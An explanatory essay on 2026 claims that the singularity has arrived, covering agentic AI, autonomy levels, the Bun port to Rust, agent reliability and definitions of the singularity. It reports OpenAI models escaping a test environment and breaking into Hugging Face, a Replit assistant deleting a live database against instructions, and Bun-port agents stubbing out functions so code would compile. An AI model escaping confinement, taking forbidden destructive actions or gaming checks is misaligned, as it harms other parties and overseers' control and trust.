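# Agentic AI and the debate over how close a technological singularity is

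## The claim that the singularity has begun

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), advances so fast that people can no longer predict or control its course. The mathematician John von Neumann first proposed the idea in the 1950s, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, and science fiction later popularized it. In 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies began to describe the present as the singularity.

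The bluntest claim came from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 25 July 2026, in *How to Start a Startup* (2026), an episode of the podcast *Relentless*, host Ti Morse asked Altman what drives the heads of technology companies now, compared with ten years ago. "We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman answered. "This is the moment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). He also recalled colleagues discussing such a moment "at the lunch table in a very not-serious way" (Zahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*).

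Altman did not tie the claim to an event or a test result. In the longer passage in The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he describes an exponential curve with no single tipping point. He had made a similar claim in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". The July 2026 statement differed mostly in its bluntness and timing. It came only days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

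Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds rival models, made the claim first. On 31 January, commenting on Moltbook, a social network where AI programs post messages to one another, he wrote on X, "Just the very early stages of the singularity" (Fortune, 2026). On 22 July he dropped the qualification and wrote, "We are in the Singularity." Shivam's *AI singularity explained* describes Musk as endorsing Altman's framing, but the post in that article is dated three days before Altman's interview came out. Musk came closer to giving a reason in a later post, quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*: "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity."

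Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a more careful image. He closed Google's developer conference on 19 May with the words "We're at the foothills of the singularity", as Albergotti (2026) reported from the hall in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. Hassabis and his colleagues had argued beforehand over whether to end that way. A few hours later, he told Albergotti that by "singularity" he means "the era that we're in". At Stanford in June, he said that people would recognise the foothills in ten years' time (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). In July he published an essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) covered on the 14th. In it he wrote that in decades to come "we will realise we were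 standing in the foothills of the singularity". Nobody can yet check this prediction about how later generations will date the singularity's start.

According to Axios, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". It comes from the title of his 10 June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which refers throughout to "the exponential" and not to a singularity. In January he told Bloomberg at Davos that an exponential looks slow, speeds up a little "and then it just zooms past you", in remarks quoted by Fortune (2026). A February interview with him on the Dwarkesh Podcast is titled *We are near the end of the exponential*.

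The difference is partly mathematical. A quantity that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time, so no point on the curve marks a beginning. Amodei writes that if present trends last "only a year or two longer", the likely result is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", so his choice of word does not make him more cautious than the other three.

The claim drew doubt, most pointedly from the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he granted that "foothills" was the safer word and said he expected no singular moment this decade.

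### How the systems work

The AI in question is mostly language models. Software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model uses the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating this thousands of times produces an essay, a computer program or a command for other software to carry out.

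The calculation uses billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets. They start at random values. The training software gives the model a stretch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token, and adjusts every parameter to make that token slightly more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual token. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and one in a hundred gives about 4.6. In later stages, people or automatic checkers score whole answers, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Code and mathematics suit this method because software can often check the answers.

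In ordinary use, the model's parameters stay fixed. The model reads the text it is given, and once a session ends it keeps nothing unless the surrounding software saves notes. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares this to working with a brilliant recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". A company that wants a substantially more capable model therefore usually has to train again.

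When people in the industry talk about AI improving itself, they mostly mean a model that helps to build its successor, not one that rewrites its own parameters while it runs. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", a process in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then help to build the next. He distinguished this from an AI system rewriting its own code with no human involved.

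All of it depends on compute, the hardware and processing used to train and run models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A single chip performing a million billion operations a second would take around 190 years, which is why companies spread the work over many thousands of chips. They also need the same chips to serve customers and run the experiments that lead to the next model, so these uses compete for chip time.

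Amodei bases much of his confidence on compute. He describes the industry's scaling laws, backed by more than a decade of evidence, as predicting that general cognitive capabilities will rise exponentially as computing power increases. That goes further than the best-known scaling laws, which relate compute to a model's error in predicting text. Researchers have to test separately how far a drop in that error broadens a model's abilities.

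They test it mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Humanity's Last Exam, for instance, has about 2,500 questions at doctoral level. ARC-AGI uses puzzles to test whether a system can pick up a skill that its training did not cover. According to Live Science, the best ARC-AGI score on 24 July was 30.2 per cent, while people score nearly 100 per cent. A benchmark score applies to one model, on one kind of task, on one date. Scores are useful for tracking change but are poor evidence of whether a machine is "as intelligent as a person".

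### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all of them. Musk's "superhuman at many things" falls well short of superintelligence, since a machine can be superhuman at particular tasks, as pocket calculators have been at arithmetic for half a century, without exceeding people at most others.

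People define even the lower bar, AGI, differently, so they can agree on every fact about current systems and still disagree about whether it exists. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that he believed AGI had effectively arrived, as Shivam recounts. Hassabis defines it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has", and in July he still put it a few years off. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage drew up a test that most humans would fail, with ten tasks that an AGI should do at least as well as the best human experts, including writing Oscar-quality screenplays and making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize.

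Neither term means the singularity. Shivam describes the usual view, in which AGI is a milestone that could come before it. AGI could lead to the singularity because a machine with the full range of human abilities could also do the work of an AI researcher, and so improve itself. But this argument requires only the ability to do AI research. A system that was excellent at building AI but couldn't fold laundry or judge a witness's credibility might start the process without meeting any definition of AGI.

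### Why the dispute turned on agents

That narrower possibility made AI agents central to the argument. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that it can choose actions, use tools, see the results and continue towards a goal. A chatbot can suggest code for a person to try, while an agent writes the code, runs it, reads the error message and tries again. Much of the work of building an AI model follows a similar cycle, in which someone writes training code, runs an experiment, studies the result and decides what to change.

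In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described how a machine good enough at designing machines could build a better version of itself, which could build a better one still, in a loop too fast for people to follow. For decades no machine could take even a modest part in such a loop, but AI companies now use agents to build their next models. According to Amodei, AI went in four years from barely managing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, welcomed "the agentic Gemini era" at the same conference that Hassabis closed with his remark about foothills. Hassabis told Albergotti that this year felt like the beginning because "Agents are starting to work".

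Axios reported in August that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, was leaving with several colleagues to found Discovery Loop, which plans to apply its automated research system first to its own AI designs. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, had already joined OpenAI to lead work on recursive self-improvement, and Richard Socher's company Recursive Superintelligence had raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue the same goal. These moves are good evidence of what well-informed people expect, but not evidence that recursive self-improvement works. Axios also reported that humans still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure.

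Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge, accepts that agents do real engineering. He told Live Science that OpenAI had recently used them to rewrite the software that moves data around its data centres. But he says this is nothing special, because people have used tools to make better tools since the Stone Age, and programmers have done so for as long as they have had compilers, which turn human-readable code into machine instructions. A compiler speeds up a programmer but leaves the programmer to make every decision about what to build. His comparison gets much weaker if agents also come to choose the experiments and judge the results.

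### Three questions in one

The claim that the singularity has begun runs together three questions that can have different answers.

Hassabis uses "singularity" to mean an era, and in that sense it may well have begun. The claim is far stronger if the word means a point past which people can no longer predict or control events, and AI writing a great deal of code does not establish it.

Whether the singularity has begun depends on how much of the research inside AI companies is done by agents, and whether better models arrive sooner as a result. The amount of code agents write is a weak guide, since a company could hand over nearly all its programming and still have to wait for ideas, chips or experiments that take weeks to run.

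The speed-up in research from AI agents could start and then fade. Suppose that one generation of agents makes research 10 per cent faster, the next adds 5 per cent to that, the next 2.5 per cent, and so on, halving each time. Research then never gets more than about 21 per cent faster than at the start. If the gains double each time instead, to 20 per cent and then 40, research passes ten times its starting speed at the sixth generation.

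## What makes an AI system agentic

Developers turn a language model into an agent by adding a scaffold, sometimes called a harness. This is ordinary software that sends the model text and carries out the actions specified in its output. The scaffold gives the model tools, such as opening a file, running a program or searching the web. It also keeps a memory, usually the record of the session so far and sometimes notes on disk. A person supplies the goal, and a stopping rule ends the run when, for example, every test passes, the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the budget runs out.

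### One task through the loop

Suppose an online shop's software rejects 29 February as a delivery date. A programmer asks an agent to fix the bug without breaking any existing test, and limits it to 50 steps.

1. The scaffold sends the model the goal, the list of tools and some general instructions. The model outputs a request to search the code for "February".
2. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text. From this longer text the model produces a request for one of the files, which has a table giving February 28 days.
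3. The model writes a new test that orders a delivery for 29 February 2028. The scaffold runs it and it fails, which confirms the bug.
4. The model changes the code so that every fourth year is a leap year. The new test passes, but an older one now fails, because 2100 will not be a leap year.
5. The scaffold adds the error message to the text. The model writes in the rule for century years, and all the tests pass. The scaffold ends the run and shows the programmer the change.

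The model's output determined each step in that sequence, which nobody had written beforehand. The result of each step then changed the text from which the model produced the next one.

Passing tests is a convenient stopping rule for an agent, but not a very good one. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reports in its research updates, *Notes*, that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs.

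### Definitions and levels of autonomy

Published definitions differ on which systems count as agentic. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* defines agentic AI as "autonomous AI agents interacting with each other and with humans". This leaves "agent" unexplained and, taken literally, excludes a coding agent that works alone. A 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues is much stricter, reserving the word "agent" for its top level, fully autonomous AI. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) notes that most systems now called agents fall short of that level and that fully autonomous ones are not yet in operation, so no current system would count as an agent on this scale. The loop definition is less demanding because it requires the model to choose the actions but allows any degree of human supervision.

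Feng and colleagues measure that supervision separately. Their five-level scale, in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), sorts agents by what the user still has to do. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for deciding how strictly a company should govern its agents, uses the same levels.

| Level | User's role | Who does what |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Operator | The user directs every action and the agent acts on command |
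| 2 | Collaborator | User and agent plan and act together |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for the user's expertise and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent involves the user only when a risky step needs approval |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything and the user can only monitor it |

Feng and colleagues put OpenAI's Operator, which uses websites on a person's behalf, at level 2 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. At level 5 they put The AI Scientist, a system for automating research. Users of a level 5 system can only read its activity logs and press an emergency off switch. One problem they raise at level 4 is that users may stop paying attention and approve requests without checking them. An agent used this way is close to level 5 in practice.

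### Borderline cases

With a plain chatbot, the user decides each next step. But many chat products now search the web or run code before they reply, and they work as agents while producing that reply.

Companies have used fixed workflows to automate hiring, travel and purchasing since the 1990s, as Communications of the ACM recounts, with software that moves a form from one stage to the next. A workflow can include a language model, for example to sort incoming invoices, and still follow a route set by a programmer. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) likens level 0 of its own 0-to-5 scale to hard-coding a task.

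A thermostat runs in a loop, has a goal (the set temperature), and responds to the results of its own actions. It is an agent under the long-standing textbook definition, which counts anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. It fails the narrower definition because it has no language model and its designer fixed its response to every reading, so it never chooses between ways of reaching its goal.

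A script that calls a language model once, for example to summarise an email, is not agentic, however capable the model is, because the model's output never leads to an action whose result is returned to the model. A programmer could make it an agent in an afternoon by adding a loop and a few tools.

A coding agent that starts copies of itself is clearly agentic, since starting a copy is just one more tool it can use. It is also a multi-agent system, in which several agents work side by side or exchange messages. Whether to count one agent or ten is partly a matter of convention. If the first copy assigns the subtasks and combines the results, there is a single overall goal, and it makes sense to speak of one system. But each copy works from its own text and cannot see what the others are doing unless they share files or messages.

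### Agency, autonomy and intelligence

Agency here means choosing actions in pursuit of a goal. Autonomy is how much control people have handed over to the system, and *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) treats it in roughly the same way. Intelligence is how well a system handles difficult problems.

An AI system's autonomy, intelligence and agency can each change without the other two changing. If a shop's programmer lets an agent publish a software fix without approval, the agent becomes more autonomous, though its model and loop are unchanged. If a company puts a stronger model behind a plain chatbot, the chatbot becomes more intelligent but still only answers. Putting an old, weak model into a loop with tools gives it agency without making it more intelligent, and a user can still insist on approving every command.

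In practice, autonomy and capability tend to rise together, because people delegate more to systems that make fewer mistakes. Morris and colleagues expect autonomy to grow as systems progress towards AGI. But a company can hand over control too early, so running unsupervised is not in itself evidence that an agent is very intelligent.

### The Bun port

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), published in July, describes how agents translated Bun, Jarred Sumner's widely used program for running and building JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, in which programmers manage memory by hand, and many of its crashes came from mistakes in doing so. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of its model Claude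 Fable 5.

Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to map Zig patterns to Rust, and had it write the conclusions into a guide. A second file recorded how long each piece of data should stay in memory. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 files. One copy of Claude wrote each new file, two others looked for faults, and a fourth applied the corrections. Sumner did not show the reviewers the writer's reasoning because he thought a model would be biased towards code it had just written. He ran about 50 workflows of this kind over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

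Writing the code was the quick part. It took about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, and at first none of it worked. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 copies. The next step was Bun's test suite, which has more than a million checks. Within two days of the first run on Bun's automatic testing servers, failing test files fell from 972 to 23. On 14 May Sumner merged about a million lines of new code. The tokens would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's standard prices.

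Copies that shared a folder disrupted one another's unsaved work until Sumner banned the commands responsible. When he asked for code that compiled, some copies replaced troublesome functions with empty ones, so he added a rule telling the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed a paragraph of justification. The finished port broke 19 things that had worked before, and the team has since fixed them all. In one case, the Zig code did necessary work inside an assertion, a check built into a program. Released versions leave out the Rust equivalent, so the work stopped happening for users but continued in the developers' own builds.

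This is one engineer's account of his employer's product, and his estimate that three engineers would have needed about a year is an untested guess. Outsiders can check parts of his account. The developer Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found a Bun version number newer than any on Bun's release page. This supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code already runs on the Rust version.

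The task also suited agents unusually well. The old program served as an exact specification, and the tests could show whether each piece behaved correctly. Sumner chose the goal and the method, monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and decided when to merge. He is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale because he was close to an observer for any single file but directed the whole process. The port combined features of workflows and agents, since the order of writing, reviewing and correcting was fixed but an agent chose its own actions within each stage.

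### Errors over a long run

A common argument is that agents should fail at jobs this long. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent success per step, an agent completes 100 steps only 37 per cent of the time. At 99.9 per cent, it completes them 90 per cent of the time. The chance of success falls below half at 69 steps for the less reliable agent and at 693 for the more reliable one, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the feasible run about ten times longer. This is one reason small gains per step can produce large gains in time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete.

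The arithmetic is right, but real steps are not independent, mainly because agents can correct their mistakes. The shop's agent needed an extra step because of the leap-year error, but the job did not fail. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1 step out of 100 but catches and repairs nine in ten of them. Only 1 step in 1,000 then does lasting damage, and the agent's chance of completing 100 steps rises to 90 per cent, from 37 per cent without repairs.

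In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested recovery by deliberately breaking tools with a probability of 20 per cent. Most models recovered and lost little accuracy. If every tool call carried that 20 per cent risk and every fault were fatal, a task with ten calls would succeed about 11 per cent of the time.

An agent that misreads an instruction, however, gets no error message like the one a broken tool returns. When the researchers reworded instructions without changing their meaning, several models did markedly worse on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. An agent that misreads the question may run the wrong search and base every later step on the result. Such mistakes make further mistakes more likely, which also breaks the independence assumption, but in the harmful direction. Some actions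 also can't be undone. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

Their main result is that reliability has improved slowly. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on GAIA and on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, and ran each task five times. They used twelve measures to assess, among other things, whether an agent gets the same result each time. Two agents that both succeed 60 per cent of the time can differ greatly in this respect. One might always solve the same 60 per cent of tasks, while the other solves every task in three runs out of five. To measure the difference, the researchers compute (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and average the results. The first agent scores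 1 and the second 0.04. An employer can use the first agent by keeping it away from the tasks it fails, but can't know which of the second agent's runs to trust.

Every model scored low on this measure. Over the two years, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Newer models made clearer progress in following the customer-service rules and estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they got no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong.

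Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, which cover a small part of what agents do, and a single scaffold for each. They did not test Claude Code or the model behind the Bun port, so their findings and Sumner's can both be right. Reviewers and a million automatic checks can make an unreliable model's work dependable, but most jobs don't have that many checks. How much unreliability matters depends on how autonomously the agent works. Rabanser and colleagues write that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable on its own.

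### Learning on the job

In remarks reported by The Week, Bostrom says AI lacks continual learning, the ability to go on learning from experience, and compares it to a recruit who is always on the first day of the job. An engineer who spent 11 days porting Bun would know it far better at the end, but a deployed model would not, because its parameters are fixed. Bostrom does grant that AI shows the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives the lack of continual learning as a reason for answering no.

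Companies cannot simply keep training an agent while it works. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, explains that if the training data covers only a new task, adjusting the parameters can wipe out earlier skills, because nothing in the calculation protects them. This is called catastrophic forgetting. Mixing old examples in with the new ones helps, but the longer a system goes on learning, the more old material it has to be retrained on. Erden concludes that current methods are completely incapable of adding knowledge without destroying existing knowledge. That is too strong for language models, which companies train in several stages without losing most of what the earlier stages taught. However, those stages are planned runs on selected data and do not happen while an agent works.

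Agents adapt through the text they are given. In the Bun port, every new copy of the agent could read Sumner's porting guide. When copies kept leaving functions empty, he changed one instruction and the problem went away within hours. But notes can hold only what someone has put into words, and they take up part of the limited text that a model can read at once.

The blogger Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks solving continual learning might bring an intelligence explosion, a huge acceleration of AI progress, even without better algorithms. A model could then combine what all its copies learn in jobs across the economy. The philosopher Toby Ord told the podcast host Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might need from six months to 20 years to reach senior-level competence, depending on the job. He agrees that pooling experience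 could shorten that time, but no number of copies can learn from events that haven't happened yet.

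## What people mean by the singularity

The intelligence explosion Patel has in mind is one of at least six things people have meant by "the singularity". The oldest meaning does not involve intelligent machines, and the newest describes a change so gradual that daily life continues through it. Each meaning requires different evidence, so the declarations of July 2026 could be right in one sense and wrong in the others.

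### A break in human affairs

The word "singularity" came into the discussion through *John von Neumann*, a memorial article by fellow mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which "human affairs, as we know them, could not continue".

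That sentence is the only record of the conversation, and Ulam does not say when it took place or which of them chose the word "singularity." The sentence immediately follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop valuing science, so it seems to be about a break in what people do and care about. It does not mention machine intelligence.

Both men knew the technical meaning of the phrase. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero. Near an essential singularity, however, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value, no matter how small the region around the point, so no trend leads up to it. They may have meant this or just liked the phrase, but an essential singularity fits a future that nobody can predict better than it fits runaway growth.

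### Good's intelligence explosion

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good argued that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

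Good's argument is sound up to the word "unquestionably". A machine that beats everyone at everything must beat them at designing machines. But its successor might be only slightly better, and might find the next improvement harder. An explosion also requires the improvements to stay large and keep coming quickly, and Good gives no reason in the famous passage to expect either.

Good then called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The online collection *All quotes from Irving John Good’s* on organism.earth omits this condition, which makes him sound less worried than he was. But his summary opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

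Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is a fair description of today's language models. He also thought its designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, but the method used to train language models mostly bypasses that step. He declined to guess what principles later machines would use.

### Vinge's superhuman intelligence

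*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) combined von Neumann's term with Good's idea of an ultraintelligent machine. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, wrote the paper for a symposium sponsored by NASA. He quoted Ulam's sentence and objected that von Neumann still seemed to have normal progress in mind. For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity". Without it, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed. So even if ordinary AI tools made the world richer and stranger, that would not be a singularity in his sense.

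Vinge also described ways a superhuman mind could arise other than as a computer. Computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, people might connect to computers so closely that they count as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain. He suspected that amplifying human intelligence would be much easier than building artificial intelligence.

Once such minds exist, he argued, people reach "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". By models he meant the assumptions people use to think about the future. He had noticed the problem among his fellow writers, who kept running into "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology carefully. The wall can't be completely opaque, because superhuman intelligence would make only some predictions impossible. A weak chess player, for example, can't predict a grandmaster's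 moves but can predict who will win.

Vinge also distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which thinks like a person but much faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which differs in kind. He doubted that speed alone could turn the first into the second, asking whether a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. The 64 copies of Claude that ported Bun in 11 days would be weakly superhuman at most.

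Vinge expected visible signs as the singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level jobs, radical ideas would spread faster, and talk of the singularity would become commonplace. Such talk is now plainly commonplace, and the automation of programming fits the first sign. But Vinge thought the event itself might still surprise even the researchers who caused it, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been "tweaking some parameters".

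### Kurzweil's merger

The inventor Ray Kurzweil did the most to popularize the word. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he observed that people have always expected the future to be much like their present. He argued that they miss exponential trends, which would lead within decades to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". In his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described this rupture as a merger of human brains with machine intelligence through implants and microscopic robots, which he estimated would happen by 2045. He kept to this view in *The Singularity Is Nearer: When We Merge with AI* (2024).

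*The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of the later book, explains that Kurzweil saw a thinking machine like HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, as "a mile marker, not an endgame". In his version of the singularity, people share in the rapid growth of intelligence, whereas in Good's the machines leave them behind.

Ray Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread outwards until the universe itself "wakes up". The historian Michael Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, objects that nobody could verify or falsify such a story without standing outside history to see how it ends. The objection holds for Kurzweil's cosmic predictions but not for the merger of humans with machines, because doctors and psychologists could use ordinary experiments to test whether implants make people much cleverer.

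### A quantity that becomes infinite

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the term "singularity" to the point at which a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it goes to infinity. In Kurzweil's case, the function is the rate of progress. But an exponential curve is finite at every date, so it has no such point. Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of exponential growth is itself growing exponentially. That curve climbs much faster, but it too stays finite.

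A quantity can reach infinity by a fixed date only if its doubling times keep shrinking. Suppose computing power takes 12 months to double, then 6, then 3, and so on. The intervals add up to 24 months, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. After ten doublings, computing power has risen about a thousandfold and 17 hours remain. The eleventh has to happen in under nine hours. No factory could build chips at that speed, so the pattern would break well before the two years were up.

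Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with the singularity, never predicted one in the mathematical sense. He expected growth that would look infinite from a limited human point of view but would actually be finite. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, are more doubtful. They observe that technologies usually improve along an S-shaped curve, accelerating at first and then levelling off.

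### Altman's gentle singularity

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman describes a singularity without a sudden break. "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes", he wrote. He argues that an exponential curve looks vertical ahead and flat behind, so living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable". He says people will still love their families and swim in lakes in the 2030s.

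Altman's version is closer to Kurzweil's than Quiroz-Gutierrez suggests when he contrasts the two and describes Kurzweil's as an unmistakable break. Kurzweil's curve is smooth too, and Altman also expects a merger, one that "happens slowly" as some people decide to "plug in". Altman differs far more from von Neumann and Vinge, because he expects human affairs as we know them to continue and people to keep making confident plans.

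It is hard to see what evidence could count against a singularity like this, since, as Quiroz-Gutierrez notes, people could treat each new AI capability as another sign that it has arrived. The essay's opening claim, that humanity is "past the event horizon", suggests a boundary with no way back, but a smooth curve has no such boundary. Marcus calls the essay self-contradictory and complains that Altman never defines the term.

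Altman offers one demanding condition, which is that AI lets people do a decade's worth of research in a year, or in a month. He writes that the rate of progress will then "obviously be quite different". That would be a speed-up of 10 or 120 times, which a company could measure.

### What would count as evidence

None of these writers set out a formal test, so the middle column of the table is a reading of what each meaning requires.

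| Meaning | What people would have to observe | Evidence to late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Von Neumann: a break in human affairs | Work, government or family life ceases in any form that people today would recognise | Not met. Some employers that cut staff for AI are hiring again, as Marcus points out |
| Good: an intelligence explosion | A machine outdoes every person at every intellectual task, and its successors improve faster and faster | Not met. Agents write much of the code behind new models, but people still set the research goals |
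| Vinge: superhuman intelligence | Minds beyond the human level drive progress, and careful forecasts stop working | Not met. AI is superhuman at particular tasks, and nobody has shown that it has made forecasting impossible |
| Kurzweil: a merger | Machines connected to people's brains make them much more intelligent | Not met. Marcus thinks it may take many decades or even centuries |
| Mathematics: infinity in finite time | Doubling times keep shrinking by a steady factor | Not testable in full. A few shrinking intervals would also fit curves that later flatten |
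| Altman: a gentle singularity | On a weak reading, AI keeps improving and people get used to it. On a strong reading, a decade of research takes a year | The weak reading is met. Nobody has shown that the strong one is |

The claim that most clearly passes in the table is also the least demanding, that improvement is steady and people get used to it. That description would also fit electric lighting or the mobile phone.

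### How the meanings come apart

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that several of these ideas contradict one another. Kurzweil predicts dates by extending his curves past the arrival of superhuman machines. If Vinge is right, nobody can do that, because the curves are among the models that people would have to discard. If Good is right, the curve should bend sharply upwards when the machines take over their own design.

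Events can be unpredictable even when no machine is improving itself. Ulam records that von Neumann's forecasts of the Second World War were mostly "amazingly correct". After the war, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once, and he was wrong because politics was hard to predict, even though no new kind of mind had appeared.

AI systems can help build their successors without speeding up progress. Suppose each new model halves the labour needed for an experiment, but its successor takes twice as many experiments to develop. New models then arrive at the same interval as before, even if AI ends up doing nearly all the work.

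Many definitions of the singularity combine two conditions, loss of control and unpredictability. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describes it as the point from which AI development is "out of human control and hard to predict". Either condition can occur without the other. An AI system could behave in surprising ways and still be easy to switch off. It could also be impossible to stop even if people could fully predict what it would do, just as they can predict the tides but can't stop them.

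People who believe AGI is here may still reject the singularity. Huang thought in March that AGI had effectively arrived, but he has since dismissed talk of the singularity and of conscious AI as speculative and "made up", according to The Week.

### The July declarations and their critics

Musk supported his declaration by saying that AI is already superhuman at many things. Good's definition requires AI to be superhuman at all things, and his argument depends on this because "all" includes designing machines. Altman describes progress as a single smooth exponential, which fits his own gentle version of the singularity but rules out the mathematical one. Neither Musk nor Altman claimed that machines had overtaken people at everything or that research had sped up tenfold.

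Marcus considered several of the definitions and found that AI met none of them. Starting with jobs, he describes a "Klarna Effect", in which employers boast of replacing staff with AI and then quietly rehire people, and he cites a Wall Street Journal report that large companies are expanding their headcount again. This is decent evidence against a transformed economy, but it has little bearing on Good's intelligence explosion, which could begin inside a few laboratories while other employers kept hiring.

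Marcus's reply on intelligence is more relevant. By his count, current AI can do at most two of the ten expert-level tasks in his bet with Brundage. The number is rough because he made the count himself, in July, and had chosen many of the tasks for their difficulty. But an AI that fails most of them is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense, since Good's machine would have to do all ten.

Much of the argument about control concerns OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Marcus stresses that a person at OpenAI launched the exercise, and that a physical firewall or the company's usual safety filters would have prevented the attack. He says people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off". Brian Jackson, research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would involve AI escaping its confinement, which happened, but also setting its own goals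 and sustaining itself, which "didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could shut them down.

Both men are right that this was not an independent machine intelligence. But OpenAI shut the models down only after they had attacked another company, so its control over them was limited. Jackson also requires AI to set its own goals, but Good's argument does not. A machine could start an intelligence explosion by following human instructions to build the best possible successor.

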